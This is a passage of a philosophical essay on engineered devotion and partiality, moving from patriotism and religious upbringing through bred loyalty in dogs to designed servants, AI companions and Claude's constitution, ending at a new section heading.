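Simon Keller argues that patriotism inevitably tends toward bad faith, which means hiding unpleasant truths from oneself. In Keller's view, patriots love their country because it is theirs, much as a son loves his father for being his father. But the son needn't think his father is better than other men, whereas patriots must believe their country has real merits that make it worthy of loyalty. Since their love doesn't depend on those merits, it won't fade when they see evidence that the country lacks them, so they will be tempted to distort the evidence.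 Callan gives the example of American infantrymen in the Second World War who believed their tanks were the best in the world. Only the brightest noticed that some German tanks had better guns, and they found the discovery demoralizing.

If Keller is right, teaching patriotism comes close to indoctrination even when the teacher never lies, because the attachment itself makes children less able to judge their country fairly.

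Callan replies that Keller confuses a country with its state. He discusses Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian authorities imprisoned and tortured for her part in protests. In her cell she consoled herself with the thought that she would still have Iran. She loved its people and its medieval poets, not its government, and hoped for a tolerant society. Callan thinks the dignity and welfare of more than 70 million Iranians are an excellent justification for such a love. Her love doesn't depend on Iran having a glorious record, so she has much less to hide from herself.

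Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, finds this too easy, because unjust governments often have the active support of many of their people. Someone who goes on hoping for a better Iran whatever Iranians do may be deceiving herself too. Costa thinks Hecht is a better counterexample to Keller, because Hecht was willing to die for his country but gave up his patriotism when he saw what his compatriots could do. Keller could say that Hecht's bad faith was there all along and only gave way under extreme pressure, but then no evidence could count against his theory. Costa concludes that patriotism without bad faith is possible but fragile. She also thinks bad faith is common enough to make patriotic education a poor idea.

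Callan's defense also doesn't explain why Ghahramani should put Iranians ahead of Peruvians. The dignity of Iranians gives her a reason to care about them, but it gives a Peruvian the same reason. William Galston, in *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008), asks why it should be admirable for parents to die for their children but not for citizens to die for their country. One answer is that parents know their children and are responsible for them, while most compatriots never meet. If a Norwegian saw a Norwegian and a Dane drowning, it would be strange to save the Norwegian because of nationality, no matter how often the rescuer had sung the anthem at school.

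Compatriots pay into the same hospitals, obey the same laws and can vote to change them, so a Norwegian may reasonably want her taxes to pay for Norwegian pensions before Danish ones. But this applies equally to a Norwegian who feels nothing for the flag. Schools add motivation, and they can do so well or badly. Pupils who learn about their country's massacres as well as its poets are more likely to notice when looking after their own people has turned into robbing others.

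### Believers and the open future

In 1937 the Catholic writer W. I. McGucken said that the Catholic educator "makes no apology for indoctrinating" children about God, since schools also indoctrinate them with the multiplication table. Few religious educators would say so now. Hand has argued that schools indoctrinate children if they succeed in teaching them to believe a religion. He says nobody knows whether religious claims are true, so evidence can't be what persuades the children.

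Ronald Laura and Michael Leahy reply that every system of thought rests on some basic beliefs that people absorb before they can reason and that resist refutation. That may be true, but the same reasoning would defend the teachings of a murderous sect as well as those of a village church. Hand's argument is also about belief, whereas a girl may love her congregation for its hymns, its suppers and the old man who taught her to fish, and go on loving it after she stops believing in God.

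Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* offers an objection that applies to loyalty as well as belief. Feinberg says children have some rights "in trust". A small child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to do so by making the choice impossible before she grows up. His main example is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Such children may be well prepared for life on an Amish farm but for little else.

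Parents can't keep every future open, though. A girl who spends her childhood learning the violin won't also become an Olympic gymnast. Claudia Mills objects that children who sample a little of everything may miss what they would gain by living within one tradition. A child who visits a different place of worship each week learns about religions but may never find out what it is like to have one. The right to an open future is more plausible if it demands only that a child grow up able to understand some real alternatives and take them up without unbearable hardship. A religious upbringing can meet that standard, but not if it leaves the child unable to earn a living outside the community.

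If lightning burned down two barns on the same night, one belonging to a member of an Amish congregation and the other to a neighbor outside it, it would seem permissible for the congregation to rebuild its member's barn first, because the members have relied on one another's help for years and the man whose barn burned has helped rebuild theirs. This reason for favoring a fellow believer would hold even if their theology were false. It would not justify members of a sect in handing their savings to a leader who gives them nothing back, because he has not helped them in return, only trained them to adore him. Nor would it justify a congregation in protecting an elder who has abused a child.

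### When people can question it later

Children can't postpone all loyalties until adulthood. The philosopher Thomas Green therefore argued that adults may instill some beliefs without giving reasons, provided that the beliefs can later be "redeemed by reasons". Haji and Cuypers similarly judge a child's first values by whether they are compatible with her becoming a responsible adult. Costa likewise argues that patriots who learned false stories from people they trusted aren't guilty of bad faith if they remain able to reassess those stories when they know more.

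By this standard, early training in loyalty can be legitimate if it leaves people able to question the attachment and act on their answer. Matthew Clayton thinks this isn't enough. He argues that parents shouldn't enroll their children in a religion, even if the children can leave later, because the children haven't agreed to it. But children have to grow up in some way of life, and they can't agree to a secular one either.

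A stronger worry is that the later freedom may not be real. Suppose that Miriam and Ruth grow up in the same strict congregation. At twenty, Miriam spends a year in the city, reads what former members have written about the church and decides to come home. Ruth is content to stay and says that she too is free to leave. But if she left, her parents would never speak to her again and she would lose her job in her uncle's shop. She also learned as a child that doubt is the devil's voice. Her contentment is therefore little evidence that her loyalty would survive the kind of test Miriam's has.

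Miriam and Ruth can both have good reason to help rebuild a member's barn before an outsider's, because both have lived among people who helped them. That reason can hold regardless of Miriam's year away or Ruth's fear. They are likely to differ when the elders ask them to lie for a member who has beaten his wife. Miriam can ask whether the congregation deserves that kind of loyalty, but Ruth may take the question itself as a sign that she is doing wrong.

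## What does the bred loyalty of dogs show?

Dog breeders shape loyalty before birth by choosing the parents, whereas Ruth's elders could begin shaping hers only after she was born. A puppy from a devoted line is inclined to love someone before it has met anyone, and most people don't find this sinister. If they are right, at least one kind of engineered attachment is acceptable, though perhaps for reasons that don't apply to a love drug.

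A dog's readiness to attach is partly evolved and partly the work of breeders, and nobody can say how much comes from each. In *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*, Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022) date the domestication of dogs from now extinct wolves to between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago. At first, the less fearful and less aggressive wolves probably did better around people and had more pups without anyone deliberately breeding them. Most modern breeds are less than two centuries old.

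### Foxes, genes and eye contact

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to repeat the early stages of domestication with silver foxes. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that he began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Foxes could breed only if they responded to an experimenter in a friendly way, for example by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation did so. Most of the original foxes had reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression, but *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later the foxes welcomed human contact. They also had floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts.

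Critics think the experiment changed the foxes less than people suppose. Farmers had already been breeding the founders' ancestors in captivity for about fifty years, and *Fear and Foxes* traces some of those ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Lord and colleagues object that the founders already had some of the physical traits, and that Belyaev started with a small number of unusually friendly animals. This dispute is mainly about physical traits such as ears and tails, and it remains plausible that breeding from the friendliest foxes made later foxes friendlier. But a fox that greets every experimenter isn't necessarily attached to any of them.

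The genetic evidence has the same limitation. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues, in *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (2017), compared 18 dogs with 10 wolves that were used to people. The dogs were much more sociable, and the difference was associated with variants in two genes, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome, who are missing a stretch of DNA containing these genes, are often extremely friendly, even to strangers. The result is promising but tentative because the study included so few animals, and it concerns friendliness in general.

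Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015) that when dogs gazed at their owners, the owners' oxytocin rose, and then the dogs' did too. They found no such effect in hand-raised wolves, which seldom held their owners' gaze. They then sprayed oxytocin or a placebo into the noses of 27 dogs. Females given oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and those owners' oxytocin also rose. However, the comparison between species used only 28 dogs and 11 wolves, and critics who reanalyzed the data found no significant difference between the two groups in how gaze was related to oxytocin. Dogs may well hold our gaze longer than wolves do, but it is much less certain that this gives them a unique hormonal bond with us.

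### Dogs in a strange room

In *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (1998), József Topál and colleagues tested whether dogs form attachments to their owners. They adapted Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation Test, in which an infant and its mother enter an unfamiliar room, a stranger joins them, and the mother leaves and comes back. Observers watch for the behavior that Bowlby and Ainsworth found in attached infants, and for a special greeting when the mother returns. They observed 51 dogs with their owners and found that adult dogs behaved toward their owners much as infants do toward their mothers. The dogs varied a good deal, but breed made no difference to most measures. The readiness to attach therefore seems to be a trait of dogs in general more than of breeds with a reputation for loyalty.

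Dogs also need very little contact to form an attachment. Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001), in *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers*, studied 60 dogs at two Hungarian shelters. The dogs lived in large packs and saw almost nobody except a caretaker, who came once a day. A woman spent ten minutes a day for three consecutive days with each of 40 dogs, petting, walking or playing with it. She then took the owner's role in the test. Compared with the 20 dogs that had no sessions, these dogs greeted her more eagerly, spent less time at the door while she was in the room, and were less inclined to follow the stranger out.

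Gácsi and colleagues conclude that half an hour of company can produce attachment. That conclusion is too strong if attachment has to last, because they tested the dogs immediately after the third session. The dogs also spent no more time touching the handler than the other dogs spent touching the woman who played their owner. But it is remarkable that adult dogs singled anyone out so quickly. Thielke and Udell (2019), in *Characterizing Human–Dog Attachment Relationships in Foster and Shelter Environments*, found that fewer shelter dogs were securely attached to their temporary caregivers than pet dogs were to their owners in earlier studies.

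### Wolves and pigs

If dogs could attach to people but wolves could not, the ability would look like something people had created. In 2005 Topál and colleagues seemed to find this difference. At 16 weeks, hand-raised wolves treated the person who had raised them much like a stranger, while puppies with a similar upbringing did not.

Hansen Wheat and colleagues got a different result. They raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from the age of ten days and tested them at 23 weeks. Both species greeted, followed and touched a familiar caregiver more than a stranger. The wolves paced nervously during the test, but they paced less when the caregiver came back. In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) tested 10 adult wolves and 9 dogs on leashes. Either the handler or a stranger walked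 out of sight for three minutes while the other stayed. Both species showed more stress and pulled harder to follow when the handler left, although most of the handlers hadn't raised the wolves.

Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), in *Comment on "Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation"*, deny that Hansen Wheat's wolves showed attachment. They argue that the wolves already knew the test room, so it may not have been strange enough for the test. The caregiver was one of nine who had looked after the wolves, and they may have preferred her only because they were afraid of the stranger. The wolves also tended to follow the stranger out even when the caregiver stayed. Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions within the field*, reply that the wolves' pacing proves they were under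 stress, and that this caregiver had spent more time with them than anyone else. They add that the wolves in the 2005 study had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs still lived with the people who raised them.

The dispute is partly over how much behavior the word "attachment" requires. Even Gácsi and colleagues accept that hand-raised wolves bond with their caregivers and prefer them. But Hansen Wheat's wolves had caregivers with them day and night for their first two months, whereas the shelter dogs needed only thirty minutes. Selection seems to have made bonds with people much easier to form, though it probably didn't create the ability to form them.

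Living with people isn't enough by itself to make an animal attached to them. Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024), in *Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient to trigger*, compared 17 pet dogs with 11 miniature pigs that lived as family pets. The dogs waited at the door for their owners, followed them and greeted them more than they did a stranger, but the pigs showed no significant preference. Breeders had selected the pigs' ancestors for meat and medical research, not for companionship. Gábor and colleagues attribute the difference partly to selection that made dogs more dependent on people, and partly to the close packs of their wolf ancestors. A few pigs scored as high as most of the dogs, so a pig may occasionally form the same kind of bond.

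### A readiness and a bond

Suppose Vera buys Nell, a puppy from a line that breeders selected for devotion. The breeding made it very likely that Nell would love somebody, but her bond with Vera grew because Vera fed her, walked her and sat up with her when she was ill. If Vera's neighbor had bought her, Nell would have loved the neighbor instead.

Ines's drug, by contrast, attached her to Paul in particular, and not through acquaintance with him. Nell's breeding is closer to a drug that makes someone more able to love in general, and Spreeuwenberg thinks the beloved is still the source of the love in that case. The objection that somebody else chose whom Nell would love therefore doesn't apply. Like Athena, Nell also had no earlier outlook for anyone to override.

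But a readiness to attach can be too strong. Gácsi and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which puppies kept seeking out a handler despite punishment, and in which puppies were drawn even to people who had only ever disciplined them. A dog that keeps returning to a man who kicks it is in something like Bonnie's position, and is less able to imagine leaving. Breeding dogs for devotion may also make them miserable when their owner is out. Lenkei and colleagues note that separation distress in dogs can be severe enough to count as a behavioral problem. Breeding a readiness to attach is easier to defend than implanting a bond, but only if the animal can still learn to avoid people who hurt it and can bear some time alone.

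### Can a dog love?

A dog might want its owner close, as Olivia wanted Tim, without caring how the owner fares. Stringer (2021), in *Can Our Beloved Pets Love Us Back?*, finds several scientists' arguments that dogs love us inadequate. As Cushing summarizes the objections, a dog's empathy isn't enough, because a torturer can use empathy to hurt someone more effectively. Wanting to be near a person for its own sake isn't enough either, since stalkers want that. Extreme friendliness doesn't prove love in people with Williams-Beuren syndrome, so it can't prove it in dogs. Stringer also thinks distress at separation is too self-interested to count. The best evidence that dogs love us is that they seem to care enough to try to help when we are in trouble.

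Stringer holds that love requires at least a disposition to feel affection, a concern for the other's welfare for its own sake, and a sense that the other is special and irreplaceable. He tentatively concludes that dogs can meet these conditions and that cats can't.

Some experimental evidence supports his claim about concern. In 2020 Joshua Van Bourg and colleagues shut owners in a large box and had them call for help. About a third of the 60 dogs let their owners out, and most of those that had managed to open the box for food also opened it for their owners. The dogs may have wanted company more than they wanted to help. Irreplaceability is harder to establish, since a dog that loses its owner can often attach to a new one.

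Whether Nell loves Vera also depends on the theory of love. Nell can hardly appreciate Vera's dignity in Velleman's sense, and Frankfurt would call her a wanton because she can't endorse some of her desires over others. It is easier to say that Nell loves Vera on the relationship view. Jeske, in *Sharing Our Lives with Other Species*, argues that our relationships with companion animals share features of the best friendships and aren't substitutes for human ones. Nell and Vera can have a valuable history together even if only Vera could describe it.

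### Was it wrong to breed dependence?

The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks domestication wronged animals, however kindly some owners treat them. Dogs depend on people for food, water, exercise and even permission to relieve themselves, and breeders have made them compliant enough to accept this dependence. Francione would care for the dogs that already exist but stop breeding more, even if every future dog could have a loving home. Forrest (2019), in *The Othering of Pets*, discusses both his view and the writer Stephen Budiansky's argument that animals in effect chose domestication because those that joined us flourished. Dogs now vastly outnumber wolves, but reproductive success isn't consent, and a pug that can't breathe properly doesn't benefit from the number of other pugs.

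Francione can't easily claim that Nell is worse off for having been bred, because otherwise she wouldn't exist. He can still object to the breeder's purpose. If a man could arrange for his child to need him forever, and did so because he liked being needed, he would act badly even if the child were happy. (Designing persons who want to serve raises a harder version of this problem.)

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that domestication involved serious injustice but reject extinction as the remedy. They argue that domesticated animals should now count as members of human society, because people brought them into it and left most of them with nowhere else to live. They propose a form of citizenship, under which public decisions would take account of dogs' interests and people who know individual dogs well would help interpret what those dogs want. They deny that dependence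 is undignified in itself, since everyone depends on others for part of life and some people with severe disabilities do so throughout.

This seems a better answer to dependence than Francione's, but it works only if we can tell what dogs want. Nell may look content with whatever Vera prefers because breeders selected her ancestors for pleasing people. *Being with pets* raises a similar doubt about Virginia Woolf's picture of the spaniel Flush, who wants to lie at his mistress's feet. Woolf may be describing love, or she may be giving humans a flattering picture of their own power. We can partly check what dogs want by giving them real alternatives, including other dogs, and seeing what they do. *Disconnected Lives*, a 2026 paper, objects that most experiments treat humans as the source of comfort and rarely examine how dogs calm one another.

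### What Nell owes and what people owe her

Suppose Vera and a stranger are drowning, and Vera's dog, Nell, jumps in and drags Vera out. Nell can't consider whether the stranger's life matters equally, so she has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to say that she exercised a permission. Her attachment explains her choice, and nobody would ask her to justify it. But people who use a dog's partiality do have to justify doing so. If a beach employed Nell as a rescue dog, the lifeguards shouldn't put her on duty while Vera was swimming.

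If you take a novice climber onto a glacier, you can't leave him when you get bored, because you put him where he needs you. Vera has a similar duty to look after her dog, Nell. Breeders produced an animal that needs human care, and Vera paid for that work and then made Nell depend on her in particular. She would still have this duty if she stopped loving Nell or if Nell were cold and ungrateful. Breeding also made dogs need company, so Vera fails Nell if she leaves her alone in a yard all day, even with plenty of food.

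The history of an attachment can therefore greatly affect the duties of those who caused it, even where it gives the attached party no reason to favor anyone. It can also support partiality toward the dog. If Nell and an unfamiliar dog were drowning, Vera should save Nell. Both dogs come from the same long history of breeding, so whatever humanity owes dogs in general doesn't favor Nell. Vera's reasons to favor Nell are what Vera herself has done and the years they have spent together, but neither would justify leaving a child to drown to save Nell.

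Babies have claims even though they can't complain of neglect, so Nell's inability to complain if Vera neglects her doesn't show that she has none. The breeder also remains partly responsible after the sale. Someone who selected puppies for panicking when left alone, because buyers found it flattering, would owe those dogs more than someone who bred calmer ones, and would have made it much harder for any owner to give them what they are owed.

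## Does devotion built by a designer and sold to a buyer differ in kind?

A breeder can make a puppy likely to love somebody but can't determine whom. In 2006 the philosopher Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny whose maker could choose the people it would be devoted to. The Mary Poppins 3000 leaves the assembly line wanting above all to look after Jack and Jill, the children of the family that ordered it, and hurries to their house to beg for the chance. Walker supposes that the nanny has a mind and a moral standing much like ours. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), quotes Walker's verdict that the company has made a "happy slave" and robbed it of the ability to choose its own plan of life.

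### Which buttons may we press?

Steve Petersen is the main defender of designed servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), his first work on the subject, he found very little philosophical writing on it and a consensus that such servitude would be a new form of slavery. His later essay imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person out of flesh or metal and give them almost any inborn desires. One button makes an ordinary baby. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco or loves sculpture, traits that parents already try to instill in their children. A third makes someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy. The most controversial buttons make people who love folding laundry or looking after Jack and Jill.

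Petersen can't find the point at which using the machine to make a person becomes wrong. Suppose natural selection eventually produced people with an inborn passion for sculpture. Nobody would say they lacked freedom. If the machine made an exact copy of one of them, and the copy was free too, he argues, then so is someone made with an equally strong passion for laundry. The makers aren't treating the launderer merely as a tool, because it also wants to fold laundry. They would have to let it quit if it lost interest, and if people stopped wearing clothes, they would have to dirty some for it to wash. Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy", but he doesn't trust the feeling without an argument.

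His sequence of buttons leaves out a difference between the sculptor and the nanny. The sculptor still has to find out what she wants to carve, whereas the nanny's maker has already decided which two children it will love. Spreeuwenberg made a similar distinction between drugs that help people to love and drugs that determine whom they love.

Bartek Chomanski and Maciej Musiał both object to Petersen's servants, but for different reasons. Chomanski (2019) is willing to grant that the servants could be autonomous and that everyone could gain from having them. He objects to the makers' readiness to steer others, which he regards as the vice of manipulativeness. They give a servant desires so strong that it will almost certainly never choose another career, and so treat its choice of career as theirs to make. Musiał, according to Bales (2024) in *Against Willing Servitude*, thinks that deliberately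 selecting a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy.

Musiał's claim seems too strong. Bales doubts he would be any less autonomous if a god turned out to have designed him. Chomanski may well be right, but little follows from this about what the nanny has reason to do. A manipulative matchmaker can bring about a good marriage, and the spouses then have the usual reasons to favor each other.

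### A servant with nothing to complain about

Bales tries to show that something is wrong even in the best case. He imagines a servant that is about as intelligent as a human and has moral status, meaning it matters for its own sake. It enjoys its work, never has to do anything immoral and can leave whenever it likes. It came into existence wanting to serve, so nobody had to overwrite earlier desires. But it has no desires unrelated to its service.

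Bales takes autonomy to be self-government of an appropriate kind. He assumes that it depends partly on how other people treat a person, and partly on how the person came to be as they are. For the first assumption he relies on Joseph Raz, who held that coercion and manipulation "subject the will of one person to that of another". For the second he uses Mele's case of Ann and Beth. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

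1. People hardly govern themselves if all their desires derive from what somebody else wants.
2. The willing servant vacuums because somebody wants a clean room and cooks because somebody wants to eat.
3. So what the servant wants impairs its autonomy.
4. A person's autonomy also suffers if someone gave them their desires because those desires serve that someone's interests.
5. The makers gave the servant its desires for exactly this reason.
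6. So the origin of the servant's desires impairs its autonomy too, whatever the desires are for.
7. Autonomy is a central good of a life well lived, so there is a strong reason against creating such a servant, though other reasons could outweigh it.

Bales supports the first half with Hill's example of the deferential wife, who has at least some desires of her own to neglect. For the second half, he argues that makers disrespect a being's agency when they direct it toward fulfilling their own wishes. He also appeals to Mele's account of compulsion. Mele usually defines compulsion as requiring somebody to bypass capacities the person already had, and nobody did that to this servant. But Bales reads some brief remarks of Mele's as allowing that a maker can compel a new being by giving it desires it can never shed.

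The first half of the argument applies to fewer beings than one might expect. A robot that simply loves folding laundry doesn't fold because anyone wants it to. The nanny doesn't fit well either, because it wants Jack to thrive even when he or his parents want something else. A good nanny refuses him a third ice cream and might argue with his father about bedtime. A being can be devoted without being servile, and attachment in the sense used here requires only devotion.

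The second half covers all these beings, but it is hard to limit. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that education also narrows the range of lives that people find appealing or can even understand, so autonomy can't require that nobody has narrowed it. Bales accepts outside influence, even when it is intended, as long as it doesn't mark the person out as subservient. But suppose a couple teach their daughter to love sailing because they need a third person to crew their boat. They encouraged that love to serve their own interests, yet it seems to be her own if she can take up the piano instead.

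Bales concedes something close to this. He suspects that a designed being can keep its autonomy if its maker chooses its goals to help it flourish and gives it substantial freedom in how to pursue them. The sailing case suggests that this freedom matters more than the maker's motive. A greedy company that built nannies able to come to prefer gardening would damage their autonomy less than a kind inventor who built nannies that could not.

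Petersen also asks whom the makers could have wronged. A different button would have produced a different person, so the launderer can't say it would have been better off as a sculptor. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband may wrong his wife by secretly changing her restaurant order to something healthier, even if she enjoys it just as much. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist.

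### Klara and the willing cow

In Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is an "Artificial Friend", a robot whose makers designed her to devote herself to one child, a disabled girl named Josie. Klara would give her life to make Josie's even modestly better. At the end she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls the creation of such a being "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity". He grants that Klara makes nobody unhappy, but objects that she matters as much as Josie and can't appreciate this.

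In Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a talking cow recommends parts of its own body to diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself when one of them orders steaks. The scene makes the fault easier to see, and even Petersen thinks creating this animal would probably be wrong.

Schwitzgebel argues that recognizing one's own worth is good in itself. Most of us think it is good to recognize everyone else's worth, and it would be odd if oneself were the only exception. It would be like seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, realizing that one of them is you, and concluding that this passenger alone doesn't deserve your respect.

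Schwitzgebel has no objection to humble work. A man called Cam has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot with self-respect could choose a similar life, but it would leave if conditions became bad enough, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it.

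One can reply that serving others deprives Klara of nothing she ever wanted, and that wanting independence might only have made her miserable. Schwitzgebel answers with the example of a couple who have a child, planning to give it a happy life until the age of nine and then kill it painlessly so that they can spend their money on other things. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly.

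His example shows that a life worth living doesn't excuse everything its makers plan for it. It isn't a very close match for Klara, though, because a nine-year-old presumably wants to go on living, whereas nobody thwarts Klara's wishes. In her case, Schwitzgebel has to rely on his claim that self-respect is valuable even when it doesn't affect anyone's happiness. He accepts that classical utilitarians will reject this. People who share his view can say that Klara lacks something important, but not that she has lost anything.

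Self-respect concerns how Klara weighs her own interests against Josie's, while favoritism concerns how she weighs Josie's interests against another child's. If Klara learned to value herself properly, she might refuse to risk her life to fetch Josie's hat from a river, but she could still swim to Josie first if Josie and a stranger were both drowning. Schwitzgebel thinks it can be admirable for a soldier to die to save a friend, but a mistake to die to spare the friend a 5 percent risk of death. So his argument may show that nobody should build Klara and still not show that she is wrong to put Josie first.

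### Warmth that comes from training

People already pay for AI companions that sound devoted. These companions run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then score a model's answers and adjust it to produce more like the ones that score well. If those answers are patient and affectionate, the model becomes more so. A companion service may also give the model written instructions about which character to play and notes on what the user has told it before.

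Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could have any attachments. Reinecke and Earp, in a 2025 article on the norms people apply to AI, assume that AI systems have no desires or interests and won't have any for the foreseeable future. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) defends the view that a system can have real satisfactions and disappointments, whether or not it feels anything. It treats these as functional states, which are real if they affect what the system does and the system has an organized standpoint on its own past and future. Even on that view, a model equally warm toward millions of people needn't be attached to any of them. A companion that remembers one user and acts differently because of those memories would be a better candidate for attachment.

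Some developers now discuss whether the values they train into a model can be its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that during training Claude uses these principles to criticize and revise its own answers. Askell and her colleagues hope Claude's choices can still be its own. They point out that everybody's character comes from somewhere, and that Claude's actions could be a coherent expression of who it is and one that it endorses.

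That is close to the structural view, and it has the same problem as Beth's gratitude to her dean, because training can produce the endorsement along with the values. Anthropic acknowledges this and doesn't treat Claude's agreement as strong evidence that the values are right. It also doesn't want Claude to value obedience for its own sake, so Claude isn't meant to be a mere servant in Bales's sense. But Anthropic does want Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development. Schwitzgebel would object to designing a person that way, and he advises against building such a system unless we know it isn't a person.

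It is also unclear whether trained dispositions are built in or induced. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary AI called Emma. Her makers can't create her already wholeheartedly endorsing her servitude, as the users of Petersen's machine could. If a model had wishes of its own before later training changed them, its situation would be more like Beth's than like that of Athena, the woman who came into existence already loving Leo. Bales mentions that training could amount to brainwashing but sets the possibility aside.

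*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a way to avoid these questions by treating an AI's autonomy as a status that people grant. Respecting that autonomy then means acknowledging what the AI's designers built it to do or what others permit it to do. This would give a servant very little protection, since its maker could reduce what respecting its autonomy requires by designing it to do less.

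In 2017, Nyholm and Lily Frank asked whether robots and people could love each other. They considered three things people associate with love: being a good match, valuing each other as particular individuals, and commitment. They concluded that mutual love with a robot isn't impossible, but nobody is likely to build a sufficiently sophisticated robot soon. In 2019, they turned to robots that merely appear to love their owners. They worried that companies might take advantage of emotionally vulnerable customers, deceive them about what the robot feels, and keep them from more meaningful relationships with people.

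Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, propose that designers should make AI systems prompt emotions that suit what the systems are really like. In one of their examples, a parent is tempted to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that should pay for a child's emergency dental care. The parent's attachment may be real, but if the chatbot has no interests, the parent has nothing to weigh against the child's toothache. The opposite mistake is also possible if a company creates assistants that long for time off and trains them to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week. A product's claims about its devotion are therefore poor evidence of whether it is devoted or happy to be.

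### Who decides how a companion behaves?

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which they treat as friends or partners. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company considered selling itself or raising new capital, and talked with possible buyers.

Imagine a woman who has talked to the same character every night for two years. She wants it to stay kind to her and keep her secrets. Suppose the company that runs the character then sells the platform. The seller wants a good price. The new owner could decide how the character behaves, and might want it to keep her talking for longer or cost less to run. Nothing the character tells her need reveal which of these aims is shaping its manner. The arrangement has three parties even when the conversation seems to have two, and Reinecke and Earp ask how the developer's presence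 affects the give-and-take between a person and an AI. (What happens to devotion that changes its object on resale is a further question.)

A model's maker has similar power without any sale. Anthropic can revise Claude's constitution, and Lawfare asks whether outside examiners will have any meaningful authority to amend it.

### What sale adds

Suppose Walker's nanny exists and is a person, and that Jack and a stranger's child are drowning. Who bought the nanny determined which children it would love, and the company that sold it can still change how it feels. Both facts come from its sale and not from its design alone.

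The payment explains why the nanny loves Jack and not the boy next door, but it isn't a reason for or against saving Jack. The same would be true of a winning ticket if the company had given its nannies away by lottery, and it is true of the seating plan that put Hanna next to Tom. Who paid doesn't matter on Frankfurt's view or Kolodny's. On Frankfurt's view, the nanny's love gives it a reason to save Jack on its first day, while on Kolodny's, the nanny first needs a shared history with him.

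A human nanny would have a further reason to favor Jack from her first day, because she agreed to look after him in return for wages. The robot made no such agreement. Jack's parents have a contract with the company, so they might demand their money back if the robot saves the other child, but they can't accuse the robot of breaking a promise. Payment also raises a problem of fairness. If only rich families can afford devoted rescuers, poorer parents have grounds for complaint, though this concerns how society distributes protection, not what the robot should do once it loves Jack.

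The company's control matters more. A breeder can't change a dog's affections once the buyer has taken it home, but a company could change its nannies with an overnight update. If the company never uses this power, merely having it doesn't seem to cancel the nanny's reasons. Hanna's ten years with Tom would still count even if a surgeon could have ended her love but didn't. The power does make the nanny's devotion less secure, since it will last only as long as the company wants it to.

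Now suppose the company uses its power to make the nanny fonder of Jack whenever his parents renew their subscription and cooler whenever they pay late. This is a clear case of what Raz objected to, because the company keeps subjecting the nanny's will to its own. Paul drugged Ines only once, but the company can keep intervening, like the scientists who manipulate Professor Plum by pressing a button in Pereboom's first case. If the company intervened directly enough during the rescue, Buckareff could say that the rescue was no longer an exercise of the nanny's own agency. The nanny's years of looking after Jack would still give it whatever reason they gave it before, but we could no longer assume it was acting on that reason.

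Control can also redirect favoritism without anyone noticing. If the company makes the nanny recommend expensive tutoring that Jack doesn't need, the nanny serves the company's interests while believing that it serves his. Its love may still give it a reason to put Jack first, but the company has prevented it from doing so. This kind of continuing control is the best reason to think that sold devotion differs in kind from a well-bred dog's, and it would be just as worrying if the company had given the nanny away.

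Sale can also weaken the buyer's claim. If Jack's father had ordered a servant built to love *him*, he would be in much the same position as the dinner guest who drugged A. He would have arranged another person's devotion for his own benefit, and he could hardly complain if the servant saved someone else. But Jack didn't order the nanny, and if he has grown up relying on it, and it has fed him and sat up with him when he was ill, he can say "You should have come for me" without appealing to his parents' purchase.

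## Is it still love if the devotion passes to the next owner?

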